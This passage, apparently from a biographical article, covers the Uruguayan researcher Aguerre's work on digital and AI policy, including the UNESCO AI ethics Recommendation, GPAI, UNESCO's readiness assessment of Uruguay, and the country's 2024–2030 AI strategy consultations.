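They were right about PIX, but a system that large is very unlikely to be short of data. A small lender in Paraguay or a rural hospital may have too few records to train a model. The authors conceded that some innovations in the region might need synthetic data, but they did not examine a case where real data were scarce, which would have been a harder test of their argument.

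### Uruguay's digital agenda

In the most recent of these works, *From Global to Local*, Aguerre, Dodel and Rosso (2026) studied how Uruguay's digital agenda developed from 2007 to 2025 and what values lay behind it. The agenda is the government's continuing programme for digital policy.

The study used the Comparative Agendas Project's method, in which researchers sort the contents of policy documents into a standard list of topics. Its list had 20 policy sectors, such as education or health, and more than 200 subtopics. The counts show when a government writes more about one topic and less about another, and other researchers can compare them with counts from another country.

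Uruguay's government established the agenda between 2007 and 2010, expanded it between 2011 and 2015, and consolidated it from 2016 to 2025. The agenda continued without interruption, which made Uruguay stand out in Latin America. The authors credited national agencies with much of this stability. They also found a consistent preference for digital inclusion and what they call a digital welfare state, along with support for the liberal international order of internet governance. Uruguay shared some of these preferences with the European Union and with eLAC, the regional digital agenda.

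Counting topics measures what a government pays attention to, but not much about its results. A plan can mention rural schools many times without any of them being connected to the internet. A study of one unusually stable country also cannot explain why other countries discontinued their agendas.

The findings add to Aguerre's thesis, in which she stressed how national politics pulled registries in different directions. She and her colleagues found that the Uruguayan state had stayed close to international norms while using its digital agenda for its own social policy.

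### Her own account

On her profile at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay, Aguerre names her subject as "general purpose technologies", meaning technologies that many parts of society can use, such as electricity. She studies the local forms they take outside the Global North, and calls the globalisation that spreads them "neither homogeneous nor just".

This description fits her work on registries very well, but her work on AI less neatly. Almost every country has a registry for its own domain, so she could compare them. AI has no equivalent, since a company in California can offer a chatbot in Montevideo without a Uruguayan organisation to run it. That leaves researchers with strategies, ethical guidelines and public agencies to study. Aguerre also wrote the profile after she took up AI, so it may make her career look more planned than it was.

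Other biographies show her subject getting broader. The ITU's 2016 biography mentions infrastructure and markets but not AI. The Internet Governance Forum's more recent one mentions both the internet and AI. The International Institute of Communications describes her subject simply as digital technologies, which she studies from a "global majority" and especially a Latin American perspective.

She does not seem to have explained the move to AI in an interview. She told Kweksilber in 2012 how she came to internet governance, but that was years before the move. She came closest in a 2024 interview with the University of Groningen, where she described how conversations in Duisburg led her to study data. But those conversations began in 2020, when she was already advising the development bank on AI.

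Her publications show that she was working on AI by 2020 and kept up her older subjects, but not why she started working on AI. She may have seen AI as the next case for her theory. CETyS may have found money for a project, or the bank may have asked for her advice because she already knew how to work with governments, companies and engineers. Any of these could have led to the same publications in the same order.

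## AI policy work for UNESCO, GPAI and Uruguay

In 2020, the year her first book on AI came out, Aguerre joined two international groups of AI experts. One drafted ethical guidelines for UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture. The other was part of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). In 2023 she was working on AI policy in Uruguay, again for UNESCO. These bodies publish most of their work under their own names, so her contribution is much harder to identify than in her books.

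### The UNESCO expert group

UNESCO's member states decided in November 2019 that the organisation should write a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Such a recommendation sets out the laws and policies governments should adopt but, unlike a treaty, does not bind them. The director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts in March 2020 to write a draft. UNESCO (2020) described them as independent, and according to IEN Europe's *Unesco to Develop the First Global Normative on the Ethics of AI*, they were men and women from every region of the world, including leading scientists.

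Aguerre's profile at the International Institute of Communications lists her as a member of the group. A speaker's profile is weaker evidence than UNESCO's own records, and this one mistakenly calls UNESCO's General Conference the "General Assembly" when describing the text's approval. But UNESCO later hired Aguerre to help apply the same Recommendation, which makes the claim easier to believe.

The 24 experts worked online because of the pandemic and had only about six weeks to write global ethical standards. They started at the end of March, met formally from 20 to 24 April, and had a first version by early May, which UNESCO issued on 15 May.

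Other organisations then commented. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* describes a joint contribution from United Nations agencies, which a committee approved in July 2020. The International Labour Organization, UNICEF and the UN human rights office helped write it. UNESCO led the drafting, so the advice to its expert group came partly from UNESCO itself. The group's revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 7 September 2020.

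In 2021, governments negotiated the text in two sessions, in April and June, starting from the experts' draft. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records around 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation on 23 November 2021.

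The UNESCO slides *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica* (González Alarcón, 2024) list the Recommendation's ten principles, which include fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and avoiding harm. Governments should also ensure that AI does not replace people's ultimate responsibility for decisions. For example, if a system wrongly refuses someone a pension, a person or an institution must still answer for the mistake. The Recommendation applies these ideas to eleven policy areas, including data, gender, health, culture and employment.

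One of the ten principles is that governance should involve many sectors and adapt as the technology changes. This is close to the multistakeholder governance that Aguerre had studied and practised for more than a decade, but there is too little evidence to credit her with it. The idea was already common across the United Nations, which had run the Internet Governance Forum along those lines since 2006. The drafts carry the group's name, not those of individual members, and 300 people had a chance to change any sentence she may have proposed.

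### The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI, an intergovernmental initiative, in June 2020. Its expert working groups carried out practical projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Member governments could nominate experts. Mexico was the only Latin American founder, so Aguerre did not get her place through Uruguay's membership.

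The evidence for her membership is her Programa FRIDA biography, which gives the years 2020–2022. The biography describes her as a current member, so 2022 may have been the planned end of her term rather than the date she left. It does not name her working group. She may have been in the data governance group, since she was studying that subject in Duisburg at the time, but this is a guess and not enough to credit her with any of the group's reports.

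The biography also describes GPAI as "organized by the OECD", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but the two had separate memberships and programmes while Aguerre belonged to GPAI. They merged their work on AI under the GPAI name in July 2024. GPAI is therefore now an OECD programme, which was not quite the case in 2020.

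### How UNESCO assesses a country

The Recommendation is the same for every government, though some have AI laws and specialised agencies and others have neither. Member states therefore asked UNESCO for a way to find out how prepared they were. UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) in Prague on 13 December 2022.

The method begins with a long questionnaire for public officials. It covers five dimensions of a country's readiness: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. UNESCO asks, for example, which ministries are responsible for governing AI, whether the government plans to set up a national AI ethics commission, and whether the government tells people when a public service uses AI to profile them or make decisions about them.

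The answers go into a report with policy recommendations. According to the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a regional index from Chile's national AI centre, workshops add information from companies and civil society before publication. This matters because a government that only described itself might leave out its failures. The RAM assesses a country's institutions, not particular AI systems. It could show whether Uruguay has a rule about telling people when a computer assesses their benefit claims, but not whether the computer treats the claimants fairly. UNESCO has a separate tool for that, the Ethical Impact Assessment.

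González Alarcón counted 58 countries at some stage of the RAM process as of November 2024. Of these, 24 had yet to begin the assessment itself, and only six had completed it and presented their results. Chile was the first country to publish a report.

### Aguerre and Uruguay's assessment

Uruguay endorsed the Recommendation and applied the RAM in 2023. AGESIC, the country's agency for electronic government and the information society, used the assessment in the first stage of revising its AI strategy.

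AGESIC listed Aguerre as a UNESCO consultant helping to apply the RAM when she attended a round table on 30 June 2023. According to her profile at the International Institute of Communications, she "developed UNESCO's RAM for Uruguay's AI strategy in 2024". AGESIC's description is more accurate, because UNESCO had launched the method before she helped to apply it in Uruguay. The different dates can be reconciled, since she was at work by mid-2023 and the final report came out in October 2024.

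She was to present it in Montevideo on 3 October, at a regional summit on AI ethics organised by UNESCO, AGESIC and the development bank CAF. The programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), gives her fifteen minutes and lists her as a professor at UCU and co-director of CETyS, with no mention of her consultancy. Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official who had moderated the July 2020 meeting at which the UN agencies agreed their advice to the expert group, was to moderate. Constanza Gómez-Mont, a contributor to Aguerre's 2020 book, was to give the opening lecture. This was a fairly small circle of specialists, and Aguerre had known some of them for years.

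### The consultations of 2023

Uruguay's 2020 AI strategy covered only digital government. AGESIC began revising it in June 2023 and held seven round tables with more than 300 people from public bodies, companies, universities and civil society. It also organised discussion groups with children and teenagers.

The first meeting took place on 28 June and continued on 6 July. AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo “Inteligencia Artificial”* (2023) records a good deal of criticism of the existing strategy, some of it from the agency's own staff. Valeria Colombo of AGESIC thought the strategy presented the benefits of AI as certain but the risks as only potential. Ana Tuduri, from the civil society group Data Uruguay, wanted measurable goals and a named body responsible for each one. Marcos Israel Cúneo of the national human rights institution asked why the state wanted to use AI at all and who would benefit.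 He thought public bodies should combine their data only when necessary, and that a person should supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights.

Aguerre is not on the list of participants. Gustavo Vázquez represented her university, UCU. UNESCO's specialists helped run the small groups, but the list leaves some of them out, so she may still have been there.

Two days after the first meeting, Aguerre joined ten other people at the round table for invited experts. AGESIC summarised what seven of the eleven said. It left out Aguerre and three of its own officials, so her omission probably means little. She may have come mainly to listen, since she was collecting information for the assessment. Because the record includes no remarks by her, none of its proposals can be attributed to her.

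Javier Barreiro, who had promoted the 2020 strategy as AGESIC's technology director, said that governance was its unfinished part. He also wanted the new strategy to reach beyond digital government. AGESIC had considered this for the 2020 strategy but decided against it, partly because it lacked the powers. For 2030 he suggested a quality seal for companies that handled data and AI ethically, and pointed out that Uruguayan call centres already competed in Europe because they met recognised quality standards.

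Agustina Pérez Comenale, a lawyer for software companies, said companies would be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms worked if the law did not protect their inventions, and she thought Uruguay was behind on intellectual property. Aiala Rosá, who leads research on language processing at the public university, was more worried about people and equipment. Her engineering faculty took in roughly 900 students a year and graduated about 100.

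### The strategy for 2024–2030

In November 2023, while the work was under way, parliament passed a law requiring AGESIC to design a strategy for both the public and private sectors. This gave Barreiro the wider scope he had wanted, though it was the law that made it compulsory, not the round table. The result was the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024–2030*, which has ten principles and three main themes: governance, national capabilities and sustainable development.

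The government based the principles on UNESCO's Recommendation and a similar OECD recommendation. Seven of UNESCO's ten principles have a clear counterpart in the strategy, including fairness, privacy, transparency and the involvement of many parties. The strategy covers human oversight under its principle on dignity and human rights, and public understanding of AI under its plans for training. It has no separate principle on proportionality, the idea that a use of AI should go no further than its purpose requires, but it favours rules that depend on the level of risk. Uruguay added principles on strengthening democracy and on responsible innovation. None of the ten creates a new legal obligation.

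The strategy also took up several of the proposals from 2023:

- **Intellectual property:** the government will look for gaps in the law, as Pérez Comenale had suggested, and will do the same for civil liability.
- **Human oversight:** people should supervise the results whenever AI makes or supports a decision. This goes further than Cúneo's proposal, which concerned decisions that might violate rights.
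- **Responsibility:** a later road map will set deadlines, targets and a responsible institution for each action, and these institutions will report publicly every six months.

The strategy does not include Barreiro's quality seal. He and another expert, Gastón Milano of the software company Genexus, had also proposed making farming a priority, which Milano argued for because Uruguay exports so much food. Both had warned that health and education were harder places to start because they involve sensitive data. The strategy mentions that AI already helps farmers detect weeds and manage irrigation, but its planned actions never mention farming, while they refer to health and education several times.

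It is also vague about governance, the part Barreiro had called unfinished. The first action is to "define and constitute" a national model for governing AI, so the government had agreed it needed one but had not yet chosen it. The government also promised to seek a national consensus on which systems are unacceptable and then consider bans or moratoriums.

The RAM's contribution is harder to identify. AGESIC used it in the diagnosis alongside a CAF tool for analysing institutions and a comparison with other countries. The strategy does not link any of its actions to a specific one of the three, and AGESIC may well have found the same problems with each. A recommendation that appeared in both the RAM report and the strategy could therefore have come from any of them, or from the consultations.

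AGESIC opened its draft to public comment on 16 September 2024, before the summit at which Aguerre was to present the report. UNESCO was helping the officials throughout, so they could have used earlier findings, but members of the public had at most three weeks to read the final report before comments closed on 21 October. The agency received 28 submissions, divided them into 78 suggestions, and accepted 63% of these in whole or in part.

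UNESCO has since backed a Uruguayan council of companies, universities and public authorities on AI ethics. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council* describes it as the first national one in the region. Aguerre returned to the government's policies as a researcher, publishing a study of Uruguay's digital agenda with two colleagues in 2026. The study covers the period up to 2025, including years when she was working on the assessment behind the country's AI strategy. This is a mild conflict of interest, though hard to avoid in a country of about three and a half million people.
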